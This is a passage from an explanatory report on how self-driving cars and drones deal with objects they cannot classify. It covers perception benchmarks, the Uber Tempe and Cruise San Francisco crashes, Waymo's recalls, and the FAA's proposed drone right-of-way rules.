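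No method leads on every benchmark. PixOOD (2026) has the best result that Mu and colleagues list for Lost and Found, with 93.6% AP and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. LARAD reached 77.8% AP there because it relies on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. But on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, PixOOD's false-positive rate was 54.3%. A manufacturer that chose a method from one benchmark could get one that performs very poorly on other kinds of unexpected object.

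Lidar results are further behind. Objects in STU are mostly less than a metre high and return fewer than 50 lidar points on average. *Neural Distribution Prior* creates training examples by raising patches of road in the lidar data into random bumps and labelling them as unknown. It reached 61.3% AP on the STU test set, compared with about 5% for the best earlier method in its comparison.

### Open-world detection

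Open-world detectors draw boxes around unknown objects and learn their classes once people have labelled them. Joseph and colleagues defined open-world detection in 2021. The main measure is unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and labels as unknown. On the standard benchmark's first task, with 20 known classes, OW-DETR scored 7.5% in 2022, PROB 19.4% in 2023 and OrthogonalDet 24.6% in 2024.

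NEST's recall of 43.5% is therefore a large improvement, but NEST still misses more than half of the unknown objects. In the other tests, with different or more known classes, its recall ranged from 29.8% to 42.5%. Part of the gain came from using more of its 100 boxes for unknown objects. With the same number of unknown boxes as each competing method, it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects.

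Unknown recall does not count false alarms, so a detector can raise it by drawing more boxes. The photographs also show everyday scenes rather than views from a moving car, so the figures are weak evidence of how many objects a car would miss on a road.

### Asking only whether space is filled

Occupancy prediction, the task in the M²-Occ tests, estimates which small cubes of space around a vehicle are filled. In principle, it can detect a mattress or a fallen tree without a class for either.

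Networks are better at estimating which space is filled than at identifying what fills it. *CGOcc* (2026) uses six cameras and divides the scene into cubes 0.4 metres wide. Its IoU (overlap between predicted and true cubes) was 56.3% for filled space regardless of class. When the class also had to be right, the average IoU across classes was 31.1%. The catch-all class "others" scored 10.5%, against 47.8% for cars. A better-performing network listed in *Gau-Occ* (2026) showed a similar gap, with 16.9% for "others" and 62.9% for cars.

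Networks can also learn to recognise filled space without class labels. In indoor tests, *GCSR-OCC* (2026) trained a network on geometry alone and scored 63.3% for filled space, higher than the networks in its comparison that had trained with full labels. In driving scenes, *UnO* (2024) found that a network recovered much more of the space occupied by road users when it learned from raw sensor data first than when it trained only on labelled boxes. The paper suggests that having to separate objects from background makes rare classes harder to learn.

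However, a network can score well overall and still miss small objects. In SemanticKITTI, a widely used driving dataset, vegetation makes up about 39% of the filled cubes and people only 0.07%, so missing every pedestrian would barely lower a network's overall score.

Unknown objects can disappear from occupancy maps. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) introduced tests for them, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ProOOD*, used these tests to improve on existing networks. In one example, the original network predicts only a few scattered cubes where a piece of clothing lies on the road. Their system restores the clothing's shape and flags it as unfamiliar by comparing its features with typical features for each class.

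On real anomalies, though, ProOOD had a precision-recall score of only 8.0%, even when flags up to 0.8 metres off counted as correct. This score, like AP, is higher when a method finds unknown objects with few false alarms. On synthetic anomalies, ProOOD reached 27.9%, about four times the 6.8% of the energy score method. Energy had the higher AUROC, 66.7% against 64.3%, so a buyer who looked only at AUROC would have chosen it despite its much lower precision-recall score.

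### Detectors that use words

Open-vocabulary detectors match parts of an image to written descriptions, using models trained on large collections of captioned pictures. A user can add "ladder" to the list of classes without retraining the detector, but someone still has to think of adding it.

Many tests hide this problem by giving the detector a list of the kinds of object in each image. *OV3D-Bench* (2026) points out that a deployed detector never has this information. It tested seven detectors under more realistic conditions and found that they failed mainly at naming objects rather than locating them. In unfamiliar outdoor scenes, an ordinary closed-set detector did as well as or better than the purpose-built systems when a vision-language model reassigned its labels.

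Language can also help rule out false alarms. A method by He and colleagues compares each region with descriptions of the known classes, so that an oddly coloured cloud still matches "sky". It had a false-positive rate of 3.5% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, against 14.6% for Mask2Anomaly, a similar method without language. On the obstacle track, which contains smaller objects, it was slightly worse, at 0.6% against 0.2%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 2.9% on the anomaly track without retraining.

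A simpler system in *Vision and Language* (2026) compares the whole camera image with phrases such as "hazard on the road" and "normal driving scene". It can warn of a hazard but doesn't show where it is, so a car could use the warning to slow down but not to steer around the hazard.

The table gives leading results from these comparisons.

| Method | Test | Result | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
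| LARAD | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 96.6% AP, 2.5% false positives | Weak on very small obstacles |
| PixOOD | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 93.6% AP, 0.5% false positives | 54.3% false positives on the anomaly track |
| Neural Distribution Prior | STU, lidar | 61.3% AP | Misses about three in four objects |
| NEST | Open-world benchmark, first task | 43.5% of unknown objects found | Misses 56.5% |
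| ProOOD | Occupancy, real anomalies | 8.0% precision-recall score | Most flags false or most objects missed |

### Does a vehicle need the label?

Some engineers argue that a car doesn't need to identify an object to avoid it. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023), a review, points out that detectors are unreliable for things they rarely encounter, such as a rolling tyre or a worker climbing out of a manhole. But even a rare solid object takes up space, so the car can divide its surroundings into cubes, estimate which are filled and how fast their contents are moving, and steer around them. According to the review, these estimates become less reliable at long range, where a fast car most needs them.

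The argument for labels is that motion shows only what an object is doing now. Zhang, Gao and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar zebra, which may start to walk, and a fallen tree, which won't. A broad label such as "animal" may be enough for the car. But when 60 classes were known and 20 were not, NEST assigned only about half of the unknown objects it found to the right broad group. Including the ones it missed, it grouped 26.7% of all unknown objects correctly.

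The best argument for labels is a plastic bag blowing across a motorway. An occupancy map shows filled space moving into the lane, so the car brakes, and the vehicle behind may hit it. A reliable "bag" label would let the car drive on, but 99% confidence isn't enough if the remaining 1% could be a child, because 1% is ten times the braking threshold of 0.1% in the earlier example. The trolley example also shows that a high percentage means little for an object outside the training data. In slow traffic, where braking does little harm, the label adds little benefit.

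Naming a fallen ladder matters much less, because the car should avoid it whatever it is called, but detecting it is difficult. A ladder lying flat might rise 10 centimetres above the road, much less than the height of a 0.4-metre cube. CGOcc's data counts the road surface as filled space, so the cubes containing the ladder may be filled whether it is there or not. Speed doesn't help either, because the ladder isn't moving. The car needs a finer measurement of height or a method that picks out anything on the road that isn't road. Anomaly segmentation does the second, but thin objects at a distance are similar to the small obstacles that LARAD handles badly.

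A person lying in the road belongs to a known class but looks unlike most of its training examples. Even small changes in posture can affect detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors missed pedestrians standing with their legs together significantly more often than those in mid-stride, and people seen from the side more often than those seen from the front or back. It didn't test people lying down. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes an off-road dataset that included falling people and mannequins lying between rows of fruit trees, because someone who has collapsed can't move out of the way. Their outlines were wider than they were tall, unlike a standing person's.

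An occupancy map could make the car stop for that person without a label, if the map showed a body lower than one of its cubes. The label becomes vital if the car is allowed to drive over low objects, which it must be to avoid stopping for every flattened cardboard box. The label also affects how the car should pass. Half a metre may be enough room for a sack of cement, but a person may roll over or try to stand up.

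## How do self-driving cars handle objects they cannot label?

When a self-driving car cannot match an object to any of its classes, it can treat the object as a generic obstacle, slow down, stop, or ask a remote operator for help. All of these fallbacks have failed on public roads. In each of the two best-documented crashes, the sensors detected the pedestrian seconds before the car hit her, but the software mishandled those detections once its classification of her became unstable.

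### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar, cameras and its own driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, and had reported no sensor faults.

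| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
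| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's self-driving software classified unknown objects as "other". It assigned most objects a goal based on their label, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would keep travelling along its lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects, predicted that they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

A second, more damaging rule made the software stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's label changed. The software could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so after most label changes it treated Herzberg as a new object that was standing still.

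At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right. That would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. The plan became impossible 0.3 seconds later.

### Why the motion history mattered more than the label

A rough calculation shows that the discarded positions could have been used to predict where Herzberg was heading. Judging by the lane widths and where the radar first detected her, she walked about 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds before impact, or 1.6 metres per second. She would have moved about 1.6 metres across the road between the lidar readings at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact. Extending that line for another 4.2 seconds puts her in the Volvo's lane.

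The car was then about 80 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It could have stopped in time without labelling her correctly, if the software had kept track of where she was going.

The correct label would have helped much less without the object's tracking history. Uber's software also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. It could predict a crossing only from their observed speed, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. If it had switched the label to "pedestrian" at 2.6 seconds, it would have started again with a single position and no observed speed.

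At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use a few earlier positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. In 0.3 seconds she would have moved only half a metre sideways, too little to outweigh the assumption that vehicles follow lanes. The software needed a longer history of her positions and a way for observed motion to override the expected goal.

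Uber later changed its software to use all of an object's earlier positions, even after the object's label changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber's own simulation, which replayed the crash data through a version from September 2018. This version recognised a pedestrian at a distance of 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time of impact. Because the new version also got the label right, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

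### A one-second delay before braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then started what Uber called action suppression, a one-second pause in which it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during the pause, but she got no alert that it had begun. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

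After the one-second delay, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would have made little difference. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit at about 35 mph because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit at about 23 mph. These estimates also ignore brake delay, but they suggest that the time lost to changing labels mattered more than the pause.

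The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber had it switch off in autonomous mode because the Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

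### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It says Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It attributes all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The board also cited Herzberg's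 crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber originally put two operators in each car but cut this to one in October 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. When police re-enacted the crash at the same time of night, the driver could see an officer standing with a bicycle from at least 194 metres away, a distance the Volvo would have covered in nearly 10 seconds. The driver in the re-enactment knew what to look for, but the distance supports the NTSB's view that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

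The board did not mention the software in its probable cause, but its findings described the software's limitations as a risk that Uber had failed to manage. This approach makes sense for a test car that relied mainly on a person for emergency braking, but it offers less guidance for cars with nobody behind the wheel.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a woman about 20 feet (6 metres) along a San Francisco street. Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and interviews with Cruise's engineers, and the published version is heavily redacted.

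The woman was crossing against the signal. Cruise's software had labelled her as a pedestrian 38 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and it tracked her as she walked through the car's lane into the next one, where a human-driven Nissan struck her at about 22 mph. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether the Nissan might knock her into it.

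Within a second of that first impact, the software began to lose her label and track. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before it hit her. The software detected an unknown object and occupied space ahead, which was enough to trigger braking and steering without a label, much as occupancy methods are meant to do. But it sent the commands only 0.25 seconds before contact, and the car slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

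To avoid her completely, the car would have had to start braking by the moment she landed. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Braking a little later could still have reduced the impact speed, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

The car then responded much worse than an attentive driver would have. Its collision system detected the impact and used the latest tracking data to locate it. That data came from lidar units that could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software wrongly classified the collision as an impact with the side of the car.

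A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop.

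After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle, including unclassified ones, as a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after a collision, this cautious default had worked as intended, but the software had her position wrong, so a correct label would not have prevented the dragging. One of the car's side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but never labelled or tracked them.

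The car stopped dragging her because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. When the car came to rest, 8.8 seconds after first hitting her, the software still had no record of a person under it.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they responded after a collision. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and the company then cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University.

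### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has also had trouble with unusual objects and situations. The table lists eight of its recalls. Each covers every car running the affected software, so the rise from 444 to 4,488 vehicles mainly reflects a growing fleet.

| Recall | Object or situation | Vehicles | Stated cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup truck towed at an angle | 444 | Software mispredicted how the truck would move | Software update |
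| June 2024 | Telephone pole | 672 | Software set the expected damage from hitting the pole too low | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | Software was prone to hitting gate-like barriers | Software update |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software put not blocking the bus ahead of staying still | Software update |
| May 2026 | Flooded lanes | 3,791 | Car could slow without stopping on faster roads | Interim limits on weather and routes |
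| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software put avoiding other hazards first, or failed to recognise the zone | Limits on freeway driving while Waymo worked on an update |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Car could enter a closed lane and keep driving | Freeway trips suspended; update not ready |
| November 2026 | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | Software did not keep to a stop command once the officer was hidden | Software update |

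Several of these failures happened after the car had recognised what was in front of it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that detects a possibly impassable flooded lane slows but may not stop. The recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty car entered a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported that Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day. These measures keep cars away from likely floods but don't improve how a car responds when it reaches one.

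According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school-bus fault came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

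The fix did not end the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of these happened after Waymo stated in a letter of 5 November 2025 that updates were in place. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, which might explain some of the five but can't explain the violations in January 2026. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked.

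Recognition was a bigger problem on freeways. The June recall followed at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the filings by the Vietnamese news outlet Tiền Phong, reports eight cases between 1 October and 6 November in which cars misread lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or roadwork vehicles. Waymo added restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a coned-off work zone three days later.

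California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A detector can label every traffic cone correctly while the software still fails to recognize that the cones together close a lane.

The recall over traffic officers most resembles the Tempe crash, because in both cases the software failed to keep information that the car had collected and still needed. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when it changed her label. Waymo's software failed to retain an officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that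 emerged from behind an obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September.

### What the car does when it is unsure

Developers' documents show that the effect of a generic class depends on how the software is programmed to respond to it. Uber's software treated objects labelled "other" as if they would not move, which made "other" one of the least cautious labels it could assign. After a collision, Cruise's software gave an unclassified object the same protection as a pedestrian. Applying Cruise's rule during normal driving would protect a person whom the classifier fails to recognise, but it would also make the car slow down for far more harmless objects.

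Cruise's 2022 safety report, quoted by Exponent, set out five levels of response to faults in the car itself. At the first, the car finished its shift and then went for repair. At the second, it completed its trip under stricter limits. At the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, a secondary system slowed it gradually and steered it away from places such as junctions before it stopped. At the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so this scheme is no longer in use.

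These levels apply when the car detects a malfunction, but a car that mislabels an object usually has no malfunction to detect. Neither the Uber car nor the Cruise car had a relevant fault before its crash. The driving software itself has to detect when its interpretation of an unfamiliar object or scene is uncertain.

When a Waymo car cannot label an object, it can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the software continues to drive. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children. It sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

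The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not explain the agent's mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the error was not unique to automation. But the car had already stopped, and it would have been better to keep waiting. A safer design would require stronger evidence to resume driving than to stay stopped, at least where children may be crossing.

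### Braking for nothing

The low braking threshold from the earlier calculation would cause many needless stops. Uber chose its one-second pause to reduce them. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, which gives a car more time to assess an object than 45 mph does.

Drivers of ordinary cars with automated features have filed hundreds of complaints about unexpected braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Within a few months the total had risen to 758, or roughly one complaint for every 550 cars. This ratio is a poor measure of how often the cars braked needlessly, because one complaint may describe many events and most drivers never file one.

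Robotaxis have the same problem. In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 258 vehicles because they could brake hard unexpectedly, after motorcyclists had run into the back of two of them. Some of Uber's test cars may also have braked for nothing. Before the Tempe crash, they had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of those another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. But human drivers also run into cars that stop for good reason, and the NTSB's summary doesn't give the reason each test car was slowing or stopped.

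### What public crash data cannot show

US companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA, but a crash report does not normally include what the software detected, which labels it assigned or what it predicted. The changing labels in the Tempe crash became public because investigators obtained the car's internal data. Without that data, a report that a test car had hit a pedestrian at night would not have shown whether the car's sensors had detected her.

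Crash data also leaves out dangerous mistakes that hurt no one. Neither the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November 2026 nor the school-bus violations behind the 2025 recall caused a collision. The Austin incident became known through video evidence and the school district's complaints.

A crash in the data may involve little or no perception failure. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If federal investigators confirm this, a count of crashes would include a case in which perception worked and omit 11 cases in which cars drove into closed lanes.

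The reports also depend on what companies choose to include. By the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew the car had dragged the woman, but they did not point this out in their first meetings with state and federal regulators. They relied on a video to show the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had also given NHTSA a false report, which left out the dragging.

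## How do drones avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position?

A drone avoids most crewed aircraft by receiving their ADS-B Out broadcasts. If an aircraft does not broadcast, the drone must detect it with a camera, microphones or radar, or rely on the aircraft's pilot to get out of the way.

By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, in which the operator cannot see the drone. Most relied on ADS-B receivers, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Those receivers can't detect an aircraft that isn't transmitting.

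### Which aircraft don't broadcast

Many of the aircraft without ADS-B Out fly at the same heights as drones. They include gliders, balloons and other aircraft with no electrical system, as well as crop dusters and some helicopters, which stay low, outside the airspace where the FAA requires ADS-B Out. The FAA can also let police and security aircraft fly with their transmitters off, and US law bars the agency from requiring the equipment on some fighters and bombers.

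Some pilots don't want to broadcast their position. General aviation groups told GAO that their members worry about privacy, for example that the authorities could use the broadcasts to catch them breaking noise rules. Even an aircraft that is broadcasting may go undetected at low altitude, because hills can block the signal.

According to AOPA (2025), at least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States have no electrical system, and the general aviation fleet has over 200,000 registered aircraft. That is roughly one in twelve if both counts cover the same kinds of aircraft. At least 17,000 aircraft therefore lack ADS-B Out, since the count omits those with electrical power but no transmitter. The count is also a poor measure of how often drones meet such aircraft, which depends on where and how low they fly.

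### From detection to manoeuvre

Detect and avoid (DAA) is the equipment and logic a drone uses to notice other aircraft and keep clear of them. Suppose a drone is flying north at 20 metres per second, and a light aircraft at the same height is flying south at 60. The drone's camera first detects the aircraft 1,600 metres ahead and 120 metres to one side.

1. **Detect.** The software finds a small moving shape in the camera image.
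2. **Track.** It links several detections into a track. Assume that this takes three seconds.
3. **Predict the closest approach.** If r is the aircraft's position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity, the time to closest approach is −(r · v) ÷ |v|². The two are closing at 80 metres per second, so they will pass 20 seconds after the first detection, 120 metres apart.
4. **Alert.** The software compares the predicted distance with "well clear", the separation that the drone is supposed to maintain. For small drones, the standards body ASTM sets this at 2,000 feet (610 metres) horizontally or 250 feet (76 metres) vertically. The predicted pass violates both limits.
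5. **Manoeuvre.** The drone turns, climbs, descends or stops. Here it descends at 5 metres per second.

Twenty seconds of warning isn't enough for the drone to stay well clear. The horizontal distance drops below 610 metres about 12.5 seconds after detection, when the drone has been descending for 9.5 seconds and is only 48 metres lower. But when the aircraft passes, the drone is 85 metres below it. This avoids a near mid-air collision, which aviation standards define as coming within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

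Some drones manoeuvre by themselves, while others wait for an operator's command. If the operator takes 12 seconds to notice the alert and respond, the drone passes 25 metres below the aircraft, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

One drone operator told GAO that its drones detect aircraft that broadcast their position from a few miles away. At three miles (4.8 km), the same aircraft would be 60 seconds away, and the drone could finish its descent with about half a minute to spare.

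### Cameras, microphones and radar

Cameras can cover the full circle around a drone, but a distant aircraft looks very small. If a camera spreads 4,000 pixels over 60 degrees, a 10-metre wingspan at 1,600 metres covers about 24 pixels, and a fuselage 1.5 metres wide covers fewer than four. At 160 metres, a bird with a one-metre wingspan looks as wide as that aircraft. This helps explain why researchers told GAO that cameras struggle to distinguish aircraft from birds. Clouds also interfere with cameras.

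Acoustic sensors recognise the sounds of particular engines and propellers and estimate their direction. They work best in quiet, remote places, because wind and road traffic create background noise. Sound also takes nearly five seconds to travel 1,600 metres, and in that time an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second moves about 280 metres. Gliders, which are among the aircraft most likely to have no transmitter, may also have no engine for the sensors to detect.

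Ground-based radar adds no weight to the drone and works at night, when cameras perform poorly. However, its range can be short, and it is hard to move, which limits the operator to one area.

| Sensor | Range | Field of view | Main errors | Weight on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | A few miles | All directions, unless terrain blocks the signal | Misses every aircraft that isn't broadcasting | None if the receiver is on the ground |
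| Camera | Depends on the lens and the aircraft's size | Up to 360 degrees | Birds, cloud, darkness | None if mounted on the ground |
| Acoustic | Best in quiet places | Gives a general direction | Wind, traffic, quiet aircraft | Microphones and processor |
| Ground radar | Can be short | Fixed area around the site | Aircraft outside its coverage | None |

GAO interviewed manufacturers, operators, pilots' groups and researchers rather than testing the sensors side by side in flight, so its comparison can't show how much better one sensor is than another. Companies' own claims also need caution. Amazon says its onboard cameras have been "proven to detect all types of aircraft", including balloons and paragliders. To judge that claim, a regulator would need to know how far away the cameras detect each type and how often they miss one.

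A drone that combines ADS-B with another sensor, such as a camera, can still detect an aircraft if someone jams GPS or the aircraft's transmitter breaks. FAA officials told GAO that this is a reason to use both.

### How much risk may remain?

Engineers summarise the performance of a DAA system as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

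A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every near collision, and 1 means it makes no difference. Engineers usually estimate the ratio by simulating many encounters. Suppose 100 of them would end in a near collision if the drone did nothing. If the system prevents 75 of these but steers the drone into 5 new ones, 30 remain and the ratio is 0.30.

ASTM's standard for smaller drones, F3442, allows a maximum risk ratio of 0.18 for aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 for those that don't. A drone can therefore meet the standard while failing to prevent three in ten near collisions with aircraft that don't broadcast. The limits on a similar ratio for losing well clear, or safe separation, are 0.40 for aircraft that broadcast and 0.50 for those that don't.

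RTCA, which writes US avionics standards, defines well clear differently for larger drones. Its DO-365 standard uses 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically for aircraft that transmit, plus a time limit of about 35 seconds. For aircraft that don't transmit, the horizontal distance drops to 2,200 feet and there is no time limit. The smaller distance lets drones meet the standard with shorter-range sensors, but it doesn't mean these aircraft are safer to approach.

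A drone with only an ADS-B receiver has a risk ratio of 1 for aircraft that don't broadcast, because it never reacts to them. The table shows the overall ratio for a drone that exactly meets ASTM's limits wherever it has a suitable sensor.

| Share of collision risk from aircraft that don't broadcast | ADS-B receiver only | Receiver plus another sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.22 |
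| 50% | 0.59 | 0.24 |

If non-broadcasting aircraft make up 10% of the original risk, they account for 38% of the risk that remains when the drone has only a receiver. A better receiver can't reduce the risk from these aircraft. The benefit of a second sensor therefore depends heavily on local traffic, which differs between a suburb and a valley where many gliders fly.

### The Part 108 proposal

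Current US rules require small drones to give way to all other aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) flying below 400 feet, according to AIN's *FAA’s BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line*.

These drones would have presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists four exceptions. The drone would have to give way if the crewed aircraft was:

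- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports;
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated category.

The proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but only in Class B or C airspace and over Category 5 areas. The table combines the two sets of rules for these aircraft.

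| Where the aircraft is | Who gives way | Must the drone be able to detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Class B or C airspace | Drone | Yes |
| Over a Category 5 area | Drone | Yes |
| Taking off or landing elsewhere | Drone | No |
| Anywhere else | Crewed aircraft | No |

Near a small rural airfield, a drone would have to give way to a landing glider that it might be unable to detect. It is also unclear when a landing begins. AOPA asked the FAA to define arrivals and departures and to clarify whether private airstrips count.

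The Category 5 requirement would also affect few operators. Those with an operating permit, the simpler form of approval, could fly only over areas up to Category 3, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They would therefore need to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B or C airspace.

The FAA argued that low-flying crewed aircraft near airports are most concentrated in Class B and C airspace, but most aircraft there must already broadcast their position. As an invented example, suppose 100 aircraft fly low through Class B and C airspace in a day and 2% don't broadcast, while 50 fly low elsewhere and 20% don't. Drones would have to detect the two non-broadcasting aircraft in Class B and C airspace but not the ten elsewhere. AOPA makes the same point about crop dusters, seaplanes and ultralights, which mostly fly where the FAA doesn't require ADS-B Out.

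Population density is also a poor guide to collision risk. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Pearl and Badgi of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argue that it indicates how much harm a falling drone could do on the ground, not how likely the drone is to hit another aircraft. Crop dusters, for example, work over fields where few people live. Pearl and Badgi recommend requiring independent detection wherever drones are reasonably likely to meet crewed aircraft that don't broadcast.

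### Can the pilot get out of the way?

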